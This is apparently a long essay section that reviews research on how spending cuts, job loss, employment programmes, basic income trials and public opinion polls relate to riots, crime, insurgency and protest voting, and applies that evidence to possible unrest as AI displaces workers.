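During the slump, the German government raised taxes and cut spending to balance its budget. In *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), Ponticelli and Voth examine how much unrest usually follows such decisions. They counted the riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in the *New York Times* for 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. The average country had about 1.5 of these events a year. In years when governments increased spending, the average was under 1.4. It was 2.7 when they cut spending by more than 3% of national income, and about 4 when they cut it by 5% or more. Tax rises had little or no effect.

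Recessions could cause both the cuts and the unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth adjusted for economic growth, population and type of government, and compared each country mainly with itself at other times. After these adjustments, cutting spending by an extra 2.5% of national income was associated with 0.16 more incidents of unrest a year per 10 million people, or about one more in a country of 60 million.

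Ponticelli and Voth also looked for cuts that governments made for reasons unrelated to conditions at home. Governments tend to copy their neighbours. When nearby countries cut spending by 1% of national income, a country cut its own by about 0.5% the next year. The researchers used this pattern to predict each government's cuts, leaving out neighbours that had unrest in case protests spread across the border. By this method, the same extra cut of 2.5% led to 1.7 more events per 10 million people, about ten times the first estimate.

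The gap may arise because governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble, which would make cuts look safer than they are in a simple comparison. It may also arise because neighbouring countries often cut spending because of a shared crisis, and the crisis itself could anger people. Ponticelli and Voth adjust for growth in the neighbouring countries, but this may not capture everything the countries had in common. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

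A rise in unemployment had no statistically significant link with unrest once the analysis included growth and spending, though comparable unemployment figures exist only from 1970. Growth had a modest effect. In the first set of estimates, a country whose economy shrinks by 2% and which cuts spending by 1% of national income can expect 0.11 events per 10 million people. The figure rises to 0.27 if the economy shrinks by 10% instead, and to 0.72 if the economy shrinks by 2% but the spending cuts equal 10% of national income.

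People seem to react more strongly to losses imposed by a government than to losses caused by the market. When a government makes cuts, protesters know who is responsible and when parliament will vote, so they know whom to blame and when to gather. In France, Prime Minister Alain Juppé presented an austerity plan to parliament on 15 November 1995, and most of the protests took place that November and December. Civil servants and public utility workers led the strikes. They still had jobs and unions, and they were protesting mainly against losses they expected.

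The effect of cuts on unrest appeared in full democracies but not in less democratic countries, perhaps because people there were afraid to protest or newspapers didn't report the protests. However, the estimate for less democratic countries is so imprecise that the effect there could be equally large. Cuts also caused more unrest in countries with more telephones per person, which Ponticelli and Voth see as suggestive evidence that being able to call one another helps protesters.

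Given this evidence, how long compensation lasts would matter during the approach to a singularity. A government might keep displaced workers calm for years with generous payments, then face serious unrest when it tried to cut the payments. It is less clear what would happen if payments grew more slowly than the economy. Ponticelli and Voth measure spending as a share of national income, so their data would count this as a cut, but people would have no announced cut to protest against.

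### Insurgents and drug gangs

In theory, people without jobs give up less by rebelling, so governments spend a lot of aid money creating work for young men in war zones. In *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2010), Berman, Callen and colleagues tested whether insurgents attack more often where unemployment is higher.

They combined household surveys on employment with military records of attacks on government and allied forces. The data covered nearly all districts of Afghanistan in 2008 and 2009, 99 districts of Iraq at three points between 2004 and 2007, and 78 provinces of the Philippines in seven years between 1997 and 2006. They estimated

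attacks per person = a + b × unemployment rate

where a can differ between districts and also changes over time for the whole country. This removes permanent differences between districts, such as religion or terrain, as well as national trends. What remains is whether a district has more attacks than usual when its unemployment is higher than usual. If jobless men join the insurgents and this leads to more attacks, b should be positive.

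The link between unemployment and attacks was negative in all three countries. The evidence from the Philippines was strong and that from Afghanistan fairly weak, but in a combined test the result was unlikely to be due to chance. The negative link is more surprising because attacks also destroy jobs, which should have produced a positive link even if unemployment had no effect on recruitment.

Berman and colleagues suggest two main explanations. One is that checkpoints and blast walls stop attacks but also keep people from getting to work or to market. The other is that poor people sell information more cheaply, so the army can buy more tips with the same budget. To support both, they measure how often insurgents attack troops without killing civilians, which should happen less often when the army makes attacks harder. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

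The result doesn't show that unemployment makes people peaceful. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2012), the researchers cautioned that unemployed men might still be drawn to the insurgents, with other factors hiding the effect. An insurgency may also have more volunteers than it can use. If it needs 50 skilled bomb-makers and neighbours who keep quiet about them, another thousand angry labourers may add little.

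The theory better fits ordinary crime, which needs less organisation. Berman and colleagues cite several studies that found that crime in the United States rises when unemployment rises or wages for legal work fall.

In *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* (2019), Melissa Dell, Benjamin Feigenberg and Kensuke Teshima studied job losses in a country where criminals were hiring. Mexican factories sold many of their goods to the United States and lost customers there when Chinese exports grew. Towns whose factories made goods that China also exported lost more jobs than similar towns whose factories didn't, for reasons unrelated to local policing or violence. This natural experiment avoids the main problem with the insurgency study, in which the army could affect both jobs and attacks.

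Job losses in Mexican towns increased cocaine trafficking and violence, particularly where international drug gangs already operated. The likely reason is that gangs could recruit workers more cheaply in these places, which made them more valuable and worth fighting over. The study doesn't rule out every other difference between the towns that might explain the result, and few countries have gangs as rich as Mexico's. But it is good evidence that unemployed people can add to violence when someone can pay them for it.

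Most of the violence had no political aim, so it doesn't resemble an uprising of the unemployed against AI. Similar violence could still weaken a government during the approach to a singularity. Police and soldiers fighting gangs have less time for other threats, and frightened voters may accept harsher rule.

### Robots and votes

Few workers in rich countries have destroyed robots, but many may have voted against the politicians in office when industries adopted them. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig tested this in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), which covers 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

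They used characteristics such as age, sex, education and region to estimate which jobs a person would probably have held before robots arrived. Comparing people by their current jobs would have been misleading, because a worker who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a taxi. They weighted each job by how easily machines could do it, and multiplied the result by how quickly the person's country was installing robots.

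For example, suppose a man would have had a 60% chance of working in a factory, where jobs score 0.8 for ease of automation, and a 40% chance of working in a shop, where jobs score 0.2. His vulnerability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If his country installs robots twice as fast as another, his exposure is twice that of a similar man in the other country.

People with greater exposure gave more support to the radical right, even after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to immigrants, traditional values, worries about status and the effects of globalisation. One weakness is that the study predicts exposure from personal characteristics instead of recording who lost a job. Education, for instance, affects a person's exposure but also influences their vote in many other ways, and no adjustment is certain to account for all of them.

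Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen studied places instead of individuals in *Political Machinery* (2018). They found that support for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election was higher in areas more exposed to robots, even after they took account of trade and offshoring. They calculated that if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency.

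Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have changed the result, as could almost anything else that moved a few votes. The study also has the same difficulty as research on the Weimar elections. If a town with many robots votes for Trump, the votes may come from displaced workers, from people who fear they will be next, or from shopkeepers who have lost customers.

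These voters turn right, although standard theory predicts that people who lose income will want more redistribution and vote for the left. Many right-wing populist parties don't support higher benefits. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) discusses earlier research in which welfare payments failed to stop displaced workers from moving towards populists. One explanation is that the payments replace people's wages without restoring their standing or sense of purpose.

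Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and sorted workers by what they valued most in their jobs. Pay came first for 26%. The others cared more about the work itself, the company of other people or their status. In general, people who worked mainly for the pay were the most negative about AI's political effects, the most in favour of redistribution and the most willing to tear down political institutions. But when workers expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, political pessimism and the belief that the system was "rigged" rose most among those who did not work mainly for the pay.

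This suggests that two groups could oppose AI for different reasons, and that money would satisfy only one of them. The evidence is indirect, because a survey taken at one time can't show whether fear of AI makes people distrust politics or whether distrustful people are more afraid of AI. Believing that the system is rigged also doesn't mean that someone will riot.

The studies of robots mostly cover factory workers in countries where most people kept their jobs. If AI affects office workers first, they may not move to the right as factory workers did. German voters in the same slump moved to opposite extremes depending on whether they had property to protect, and many office workers have a mortgaged home and a pension to lose as well as a job.

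### When job loss leads to riot, crime, withdrawal or protest votes

The evidence since 1919 gives little support to the idea that unemployment alone makes people riot. People are more likely to withdraw when the loss of work is complete, lasts for years and has no obvious culprit within reach. The employed members who keep a movement going may also leave it when they lose their jobs, as one officer of the young socialists in Marienthal did.

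Other people can change this outcome by giving the unemployed something to do. A gang can offer wages, and a paramilitary movement can offer meals, a uniform and company. The number of groups seeking recruits therefore matters at least as much as the number of people out of work. Such recruitment also makes it harder to infer what the unemployed want, since someone who joins a gang for the pay may have no grievance against the government.

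Mass protest seems to need a more definite target, such as a published plan to cut pensions, and people who still have some power, such as workers who can stop the trains. In the approach to a singularity, the largest protests could therefore come when AI threatens well-organised workers, or when a government reduces payments to people AI has already displaced. Protest voting requires much less. It takes an evening and carries no risk of arrest, so people can do it even if they have so far only taken a pay cut or felt that others are overtaking them.

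The five-step claim about a dangerous run-up to a singularity assumes that job losses lead to collective action. On this evidence, they often don't, but the fear of losing work and the loss of income or benefits sometimes do. Writers who expect unrest to follow the unemployment rate may therefore look for it too late, as resource mobilisation theory would also suggest.

### Why this evidence may not apply when most people can't work

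In most of these studies, the large majority of people still had work, with unemployment often between 5% and 25%. Extending the results to unemployment of 60% or 80% is risky for statistical reasons alone. In data from 1970 onwards, Ponticelli and Voth estimate that a one-point rise in unemployment goes with 0.008 more events of unrest per 10 million people, with a standard error of 0.078. The plausible range is therefore roughly 0.15 fewer events to 0.16 more.

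That means a rise of one or two points in unemployment has a small effect, whether it raises or lowers unrest. For a rise of 50 points, the range runs from about 7 fewer events per 10 million people to 8 more. The average is 0.7, so the data are compatible with anything from no unrest to about twelve times the usual amount. Even this range assumes that each additional point of unemployment has the same effect. That assumption could be badly wrong, because in Granovetter's model of riots, a small change can turn six rioters into a hundred.

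There is also reason to expect people to behave differently if no human work is left. They would no longer fear spoiling their chances of a future job. Their shame may disappear too. Unemployed people with working neighbours may hide at home, but they have less to be ashamed of and more people to talk to when the whole street is unemployed.

The unemployed would also gain votes. At 10% of the electorate, they need allies to win higher benefits, but at 60% they could win an election on their own if they agreed on what they wanted. That might make revolt unnecessary, provided elections still decided who gets the income from the machines. If they didn't, the unemployed majority would have a grievance and very little to lose by revolting.

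Governments would also face different limits on paying for relief. At 10% unemployment, a government can tax the other 90%, but at 80% it must tax the owners of the machines or stop paying. It might be rich enough to pay everyone well, unlike Austria in 1931, or its machines might belong to companies abroad, which would be harder to tax.

Marienthal comes closest to a society where hardly anyone can work, but it was one village in a country where most people had jobs. Outsiders set its relief payments, and energetic people could leave for Romania or Czechoslovakia. The villagers could not have changed national policy even if they had all marched on Vienna. Three-quarters of a nation could change its policy, but nobody has seen how that many people act after losing their work.

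## Experiments on whether jobs and income prevent unrest

If Mexican drug gangs could draw unemployed men into violence by paying them, offering such men better jobs or income might keep them out of it. Researchers have tested this idea with former fighters, farm labourers and people on benefits, but not yet with large numbers of people displaced by AI.

### Paying men to stay out of a war

*Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 1,123 Liberian men. Most were former fighters, and they made a living from illegal mining or from rubber plantations they had occupied. About half, chosen by lottery, were offered several months of residential farm training with counselling, followed by tools and supplies worth about $125.

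Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted the offer were farming more and making more money from it. They had cut their hours of illicit work by about a fifth but hadn't given it up.

Between the training and the follow-up, a war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters sought experienced Liberian fighters. Hardly any of the men in the trial went, so Blattman and Annan asked about earlier steps towards joining, such as talking to a former commander about the war or being willing to fight for a given fee. Men who had been through the programme showed less interest than those who had not.

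The most useful result came from men who, by mistake, never got their supplies and were expecting a cash payment later instead. They reduced their illicit work and their interest in the war the most, even though they had received less than the others.

A future payment can give a man a reason to stay home because he loses it if he leaves to fight. Suppose a recruiter offers him $500 to fight for a few months, and he could earn $450 in the same time by farming. If he has already received $100 of tools, he can sell them or leave them with his brother, so he is still $50 better off fighting. If the $100 will arrive next month and he has to be there to collect it, staying is worth $550, and he is $50 better off at home.

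The men who missed out on their supplies weren't chosen by lottery, so this comparison is weaker than the main one. Training without any supplies seems to have done little, which suggests that retraining alone may not keep displaced workers calm. The war was also a job for these men, so the result is good evidence for the theory of opportunity cost but shows much less about people who would rebel for free because they are angry.

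Another trial in Liberia suggests that money can work better when people also change how they see themselves. The participants were men involved in crime in the capital, Monrovia. Some got $200, some got eight weeks of therapy meant to help them control their impulses and think of themselves as law-abiding, and some got both. Money alone and therapy alone each reduced crime temporarily. The combination produced a lasting reduction, as Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur also note in *(When) Do Anti-poverty Programs Reduce Violence?*

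### Insurance against a bad year

India's rural employment guarantee, which began in 2006, was a far larger test. It gave every rural household the right to 100 days of manual work a year at the minimum wage. The government started with 200 of the poorest districts, added 130 in 2007 and covered the rest in 2008. Many of the poorest districts were also at the centre of a long insurgency by Maoists seeking to overthrow the Indian state.

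Farm incomes in India depend heavily on the monsoon, and violence did too before the public works scheme. Fetzer, in *Non-Technical Summary*, reports that 1% more monsoon rain raised farm output by 0.45% and reduced participation in the scheme by 0.458%. At that rate, a monsoon with 10% less rain than usual would shrink output by about 4.5% and increase participation by about 4.6%. Once a district had the scheme, a bad monsoon no longer led to lower farm wages or more conflict. Labourers who never used the scheme gained too, because farmers could no longer cut their wages so far in a bad year. SabrangIndia, a news site, quotes Fetzer as saying that conflict fell by up to 50% in the districts that depended most on rain.

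Dasgupta and colleagues compared districts that had just joined the scheme with districts whose status hadn't changed. They counted attacks reported in local-language newspapers, because the English-language press misses much of what happens far from cities. In 2008 there were 619 violent incidents and 751 deaths. They estimate that without the scheme there would have been 1,440 incidents and 2,030 deaths.

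Almost all of this reduction occurred in the half of districts where the state worked best, as measured by how many villages had a paved road, a primary school, a health centre and a farm credit co-operative. In the other half, the scheme made essentially no difference. Some officials rationed the jobs or pocketed the wages, which left people with little benefit from their legal right to work.

Khanna and Zimmermann, in *Guns and butter?*, found the opposite effect in the first year. They compared districts just poor enough to get the scheme early with districts that just missed the cut-off, and estimated that the scheme led to about 368 more incidents and 914 more deaths over the following year. The death figure is larger than the total that Dasgupta and colleagues counted for 2008, so its exact size is doubtful, but the pattern of violence is still informative. The police started more of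 the attacks, most of the additional dead were insurgents, and insurgents seem to have attacked more civilians.

Khanna and Zimmermann favour the explanation that the scheme made villagers more willing to tell the police where the insurgents were. In their account, the police then attacked, and insurgents took revenge on suspected informers. If so, violence would rise at first and fall later as the insurgents lost, which would fit the long-run results of the other two studies. The scheme had hardly raised anyone's income by then, so the villagers were probably responding to benefits they expected. In both India and Liberia, a believable promise seems to have changed behaviour before the money arrived.

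The long-run fall in violence could mean that fewer poor people wanted to fight, or that the state got better at finding those who did, which makes the result harder to apply to automation. A government that used payments to get information about its opponents might have fewer riots even if just as many citizens were angry.

According to The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*, on 1 July 2026 a new law replaced the scheme Fetzer studied, raising the guarantee to 125 days of work but moving 40% of the cost to the states. Nair (2026), in *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework*, describes a shift from providing work when people ask for it to planning projects from maps of what each village lacks. In Fetzer's account, the old scheme prevented violence because it grew automatically when the rains failed. If the new one doesn't, the link between bad monsoons and violence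 could return.

### Taking money away

From 2010, the British government reduced people's incomes by cutting spending on welfare and social protection by about 16% per person in real terms. Fetzer's *Did austerity cause Brexit* uses an estimate of how much one set of reforms would cost the average working-age adult in each district. The national average was about £440 a year, but district figures ranged from £177 in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town.

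Places that lost more from the cuts moved further towards the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union. Fetzer estimates that the cuts raised UKIP's vote share by 3.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Since places that voted for UKIP usually voted to leave in the 2016 referendum, he calculates that support for leaving would have been at least 6 points lower without the cuts. Leave won with 52%, so a drop of that size would have reversed the result.

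Fetzer also followed individuals over time. One reform, which its opponents called the "bedroom tax", reduced housing benefit for people in social housing who had a spare room. Affected tenants fell behind with their rent and moved towards UKIP. People who lost benefits also became more likely to agree that public officials didn't care about them and that their vote was unlikely to make a difference.

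The political scientist Robert Ford objected that UKIP did best among voters who thought the cuts had not gone far enough. Fetzer (2019) replies in *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* that very few people held this view. About 6% of UKIP's voters wanted the cuts to go much further, compared with 1.6% of other voters. About half of UKIP's voters thought the cuts had already gone too far.

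Two other critics suggested that UKIP had simply become better at campaigning. Fetzer found no sign that the party had targeted the areas with the largest cuts, but he admits that the data are imperfect. Perhaps the hardest problem, raised by a reader, is that the places hit hardest were those where most people had depended on benefits to begin with, and they might have turned to UKIP anyway. The evidence on individuals helps address this, because it shows people changing their minds after their own benefits fell. The abstract of the published paper, *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2019), is fairly cautious and describes the link with UKIP as a "significant association".

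Even a modest effect could have mattered a lot. Fetzer argues that there might have been no referendum without the cuts. David Cameron, the prime minister, had promised one, but he expected the 2015 election to produce another coalition, which would have given him a reason not to hold it. But in areas with large cuts, many former supporters of his coalition partners, the Liberal Democrats, moved to UKIP. The Liberal Democrats collapsed, the Conservatives won outright and Cameron had to keep his promise. By 2017, the voters who had switched from the Liberal Democrats to UKIP were much more likely than others to regret voting to leave.

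These voters may have been "irrational" in that leaving the European Union would not restore their housing benefit. But in a 2014 poll, at least 26% of UKIP's voters said they supported it as a protest or because they were unhappy with the other parties. A protest vote can be a sensible way to get attention, but if enough people cast one, they also get the policy.

### Money without work

India's scheme required people to work for their money, and British benefits came with conditions, so neither shows what a basic income would do. Trials of regular cash payments are closer to a basic income.

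OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from 2020, and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. The larger payments reduced work by a little over an hour a week. The payments hardly changed people's political views or how much they took part in politics. They reduced stress in the first year, but this effect had disappeared by the second.

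This suggests that a basic income wouldn't by itself make people more rebellious or more content with the political system. However, almost nobody in either group was likely to revolt, so the trial could not have detected a calming effect on people who were likely to. The trial also gave people money on top of what they already had, whereas a basic income for displaced workers would replace only part of what they had lost.

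Finland's trial is more relevant in one way, because all the participants were unemployed. In 2017 and 2018, the government paid 2,000 people €560 a month, which they could keep if they found work. In a survey near the end, they reported less mental strain than other unemployed people, and more trust in other people and in public institutions. But fewer than a third of them responded, and those who did may have been the most satisfied. The payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced, so any gain in trust probably came from losing the conditions and paperwork, not from having more money.

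Alaska has paid its residents an annual share of its oil wealth since 1982. Economists who studied police reports in Anchorage, its largest city, found fewer property crimes and more drug and alcohol incidents in the weeks after the payment. The extra money seems to have reduced theft and made it easier to buy alcohol, effects that have little to do with revolution.

### Work as well as money

In 2020, Austria's public employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. In the 1930s, psychologists had found most of Marienthal's families resigned to long unemployment. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the new programme as an experiment, which they describe in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

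Anyone who had been out of work for nine months could take part. After about eight weeks of training, some people got subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a social enterprise that carried out projects for the town. The organisers fitted the jobs to each person's needs and paid at least the collectively bargained minimum wage. Nobody who completed the training turned down a job.

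Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one from each pair to start work four months before the other. They compared the two groups while only the first was working. As expected, participants with jobs had more income and security. They also reported more structure to their days, more social contact, more recognition from others and a stronger sense of shared purpose. On scales from 0 to 1, the main effects ranged from about 0.1 to 0.65, which is very large for a social programme. Jobs had no effect on how much people trusted others or how willing they were to take risks.

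People still waiting to start in the programme felt better and rated their social standing higher than similar unemployed people in other towns did. Most of the gains came only once people had the job, but they largely persisted in later years. The programme almost eliminated long-term unemployment in the town, and there was no sign that it took jobs from anyone else.

Lehner (2023) put the budget at €7.4 million, or €29,841 per participant per year. At that price, jobs for a million people would cost about €30 billion a year before any savings on benefits. Kasy and Lehner find that the extra cost to the employment service was much smaller than the budget, because participants would otherwise have received other support.

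This trial can't show whether the gains came from the work or from the pay. Kasy and Lehner cite an experiment in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh that separates the two. Researchers gave some refugees paid work for eight weeks and gave others the same amount of money without work. The work improved people's mental wellbeing far more than the money alone. When the researchers offered to let workers carry on for another week without pay, about two-thirds agreed. This is striking because they were very poor, though they may have valued the work so much because they had almost nothing else to do.

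### Income or status

If people rebel because they have lost income, replacing the money should calm them, whether or not they have to work for it. But people who rebel over lost status and purpose would still be angry after the money arrived, and a job should calm them more than a cheque equal to its wages.

The evidence on violence mostly supports the first hypothesis. In India, conflict varied with rainfall, which changes incomes from year to year but hardly changes anyone's social standing. The Indian scheme also offered minimum-wage work such as digging ditches, which brings little prestige. In Liberia, the men whose behavior changed most were expecting a small sum of money. Neither case rules out a role for status, because the Indian scheme provided work and the Liberian one taught men a respectable trade.

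The evidence for the second hypothesis is mainly about how people feel and vote. Work improved the refugees' wellbeing far more than cash did, and earlier political research found that welfare payments didn't stop displaced workers from turning to populists. The British results fit either hypothesis. People who lost housing benefit got poorer, but officials also told them they had more room than they needed, and many concluded that officials didn't care about them.

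Each hypothesis could be right about different people, one about a labourer who may go hungry and the other about an accountant who misses a career. If so, the Indian and Liberian results are a poor guide to how office workers in rich countries would respond to AI.

Jacobs also asked workers how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs. Most would leave for an income equal to their full salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. This share was about the same at low, middle and high incomes. The median demand was 70% of salary among people who worked mainly for the pay and 80% among those who valued the work itself, nearly a quarter of whom refused every offer.

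People who cared most about status asked for the least, with a median of 60%. They were happy to give up one job because they expected to compete for a better position elsewhere. Most of them (55%) would start a business or look for another job, whereas 79% of those who worked for the pay would spend their time on leisure or travel. If machines did all the work, the status-seekers' plan would fail, and they might be the angriest group.

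A survey about leaving voluntarily also doesn't measure how people would react to being dismissed. Someone who accepts 70% of their salary to quit has made a choice and can boast about it. The same person might be furious if their employer replaced them with software, even with the same payment.

If unrest depends mainly on income, a basic income could prevent most of it, provided the payments are large enough and people believe they will last. However, a basic income would lack the condition that gave the Liberian men a reason to stay at home, and in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, unconditional payments don't reduce looting. A government could stop paying people who take part in unrest, but it could then also threaten to stop peaceful protesters' payments.

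If status matters more than income, even a generous basic income would leave many people with a grievance. Guaranteed jobs might help, and so might volunteering and caring for others. In Jacobs's survey, 57% of the people who valued the work itself said they would do these. People would still need money, because few can volunteer full time without an income.

### When there are no jobs to return to

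All of these programmes took place in economies that still needed human workers. The Liberian trainees could sell their crops, and the Indian labourers went back to the fields when the rains returned. The recipients in Texas and Illinois knew that their payments would stop after three years, so they had good reason to stay in work. A permanent income in a world without jobs might have quite different effects on how people spend their time and what they want from politics.

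Guaranteed jobs could also lose some of their value. In Gramatneusiedl, people did work that the town could use, and a job made them more like their neighbours. If machines could do the same work better and at almost no cost, everyone would know that the jobs existed only to keep people busy. Some people might not mind, just as amateur musicians enjoy playing even though recordings are better, but others might find it humiliating.

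The smaller trials also treated people individually. Blattman and Annan could measure whether a man had talked to a recruiter, but not what he would have done if a thousand angry neighbours had gathered outside his home. In Granovetter's model, calming a few people who would have started a riot could stop many others from joining in. But a payment that satisfied 95% of recipients might do very little to prevent a riot if the other 5% were the ones who would start it.

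## Surveys and survey experiments on AI and job loss

Polls about AI are much cheaper to run than trials that give people jobs or money, so polls are far more common. Most respondents have not lost work to a machine. Their answers are a reasonable guide to how they might vote, but not to whether they would riot.

### Whether people expect unrest

In April 2026, researchers at King's College London asked people directly whether AI would cause unrest, and published the answers in *AI and the Future of Work* (Policy Institute, 2026). The main sample was 2,000 people in the United Kingdom aged 16 or over, with separate samples of 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 employers. Each person chose the statement closest to their view.

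| | Public | Aged 16–29 | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 28% | 34% | 10% |
| AI will eliminate jobs, but not fast enough to cause unrest | 31% | 34% | 33% | 44% |
| New jobs will appear fast enough for society to adapt | 16% | 18% | 24% | 35% |
| Don't know | 31% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

In answer to another question, 57% of the public said that AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. Since only 22% predicted unrest, at least three-fifths of those who expected widespread unemployment did not predict unrest. But the survey offered no suitable answer for someone who expects AI to destroy jobs very quickly and people to put up with it, as the villagers of Marienthal did.

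People can expect unrest without being angry themselves. Students were the most likely to predict unrest, but about 43% of them thought AI was good for humanity, compared with 24% of the public.

### Other people's jobs

In an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), 63% of Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States. But far fewer workers fear for their own jobs. In a Gallup poll reported in Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

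The gap also appears when researchers ask the same people both questions. The Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* describes a survey of over 1,500 American workers in which 24% saw AI as a direct threat to their own career and 42% saw it as a threat to jobs more broadly. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 69% of workers in the British poll worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, but only 38% worried that AI would replace them.

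Theories of revolt based on opportunity cost depend on what people themselves stand to lose. A worker who expects to keep a job while strangers lose theirs still has wages to protect, so worry about other people's jobs seems more likely to affect votes than to start a riot. That could change quickly if AI began to replace people who had thought they were safe.

Fear of losing jobs to AI extends beyond the poor. Among Americans earning under $50,000 a year, 56% fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on, according to IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026). But in a round-up of 13 American polls described by the newsletter Aventine, white-collar workers were almost as likely as blue-collar workers to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (71% and 73%). In Britain, 45% of graduates were worried about their own jobs, compared with 34% of non-graduates. This fits Peter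 Turchin's view that AI threatens educated people, who he thinks are the most likely to lead a revolt.

Less of the recent evidence comes from poorer countries. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed survey answers given by over 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023. Education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors of whether someone feared losing work to AI and robots.

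Many people also doubt that they will share in the gains from AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a survey of over 7,300 American adults in October 2026, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. In Britain, 65% of the public thought the benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. If people already expect to be left out, a boom might not make them feel cheated in the way Ted Gurr's theory of relative deprivation describes. But they may still think they are entitled to a share.

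### How attitudes have changed

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026.

| | Concern outweighs excitement | Excitement outweighs concern | Equal amounts of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
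| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Almost all of the change happened between 2022 and 2023. The overall figures have barely moved in the three years since, even though AI has become much more capable. Those flat figures are hard to reconcile with the expectation that public anger will grow in step with AI's abilities, although concern among young adults and worry about job losses have continued to rise.

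The exact percentages depend on how the question is worded. Roser (2026) compares five recent American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and points out that many people choose a middle answer when there is one. All five still found more people with a negative view of AI than a positive one.

### When people expect mass unemployment

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked Swedes whether AI would lead to "a very large increase in unemployment" and, if so, when. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. Respondents also gave dates for two other developments, so the survey shows the order in which they expected the three.

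| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Later than that | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large rise in unemployment | 9% | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| AI does every job as well as people | 5% | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 3% | 10% | 25% | 66% |

(The people in the first column are also counted in the second.)

Most Swedes expected none of these things. About two-thirds of those who expected mass unemployment thought it would come within ten years, while just over a quarter of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence thought that would come as soon. More people also expected mass unemployment than expected AI ever to do every job. These expectations fit the claim about a dangerous run-up, which depends on mass unemployment coming first.

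These dates are probably not very reliable. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and two years of progress in AI may have changed the respondents' minds. Even experts give very different dates when the wording of the question changes. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, the researchers gave a date of 2116.

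### Support for regulation

In the British poll, 66% of the public wanted the government to regulate AI companies closely even if this slowed development. Guaranteed retraining for displaced workers had 53% support, as did funding retraining through a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Among employers, 43% opposed the tax. Aventine puts US support for government regulation of AI at 80%, and more than 70% of Americans think AI is developing "too fast", according to the Financial Times' *The coming rise of anti-AI populism*.

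This is enough support to win elections if voters care more about AI than about other issues. But respondents didn't have to choose between issues, and they could call for stricter rules on companies without giving anything up. People may object more strongly when AI affects their own town. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, including 31% who strongly opposed them.

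### Who wants to adapt and who wants to restrict

People who agree that AI threatens jobs can want quite different responses. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues try to explain these differences by asking who people think will gain and lose from AI. In November 2023 they surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's likely effects on prices, wages, hiring and the value of workers' skills.

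They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who give similar answers to many questions. Suppose that people who expect AI to replace workers usually also expect lower wages and less hiring. The method would put them in one group, even if they differ in age and income. The researchers don't choose the groups in advance, but they do name them afterwards. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, lists four:

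- Complementers think AI will help people do their jobs.
- Substituters think AI will replace workers.
- Skeptics doubt that AI will have the effects people promise.
- Uncertains don't know what to expect.

Substituters tend to support restrictive policies, such as taxes on automation, heavy regulation and limits on immigration. Complementers prefer to help workers adapt, for example through retraining and "wage insurance", according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. (Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job.)

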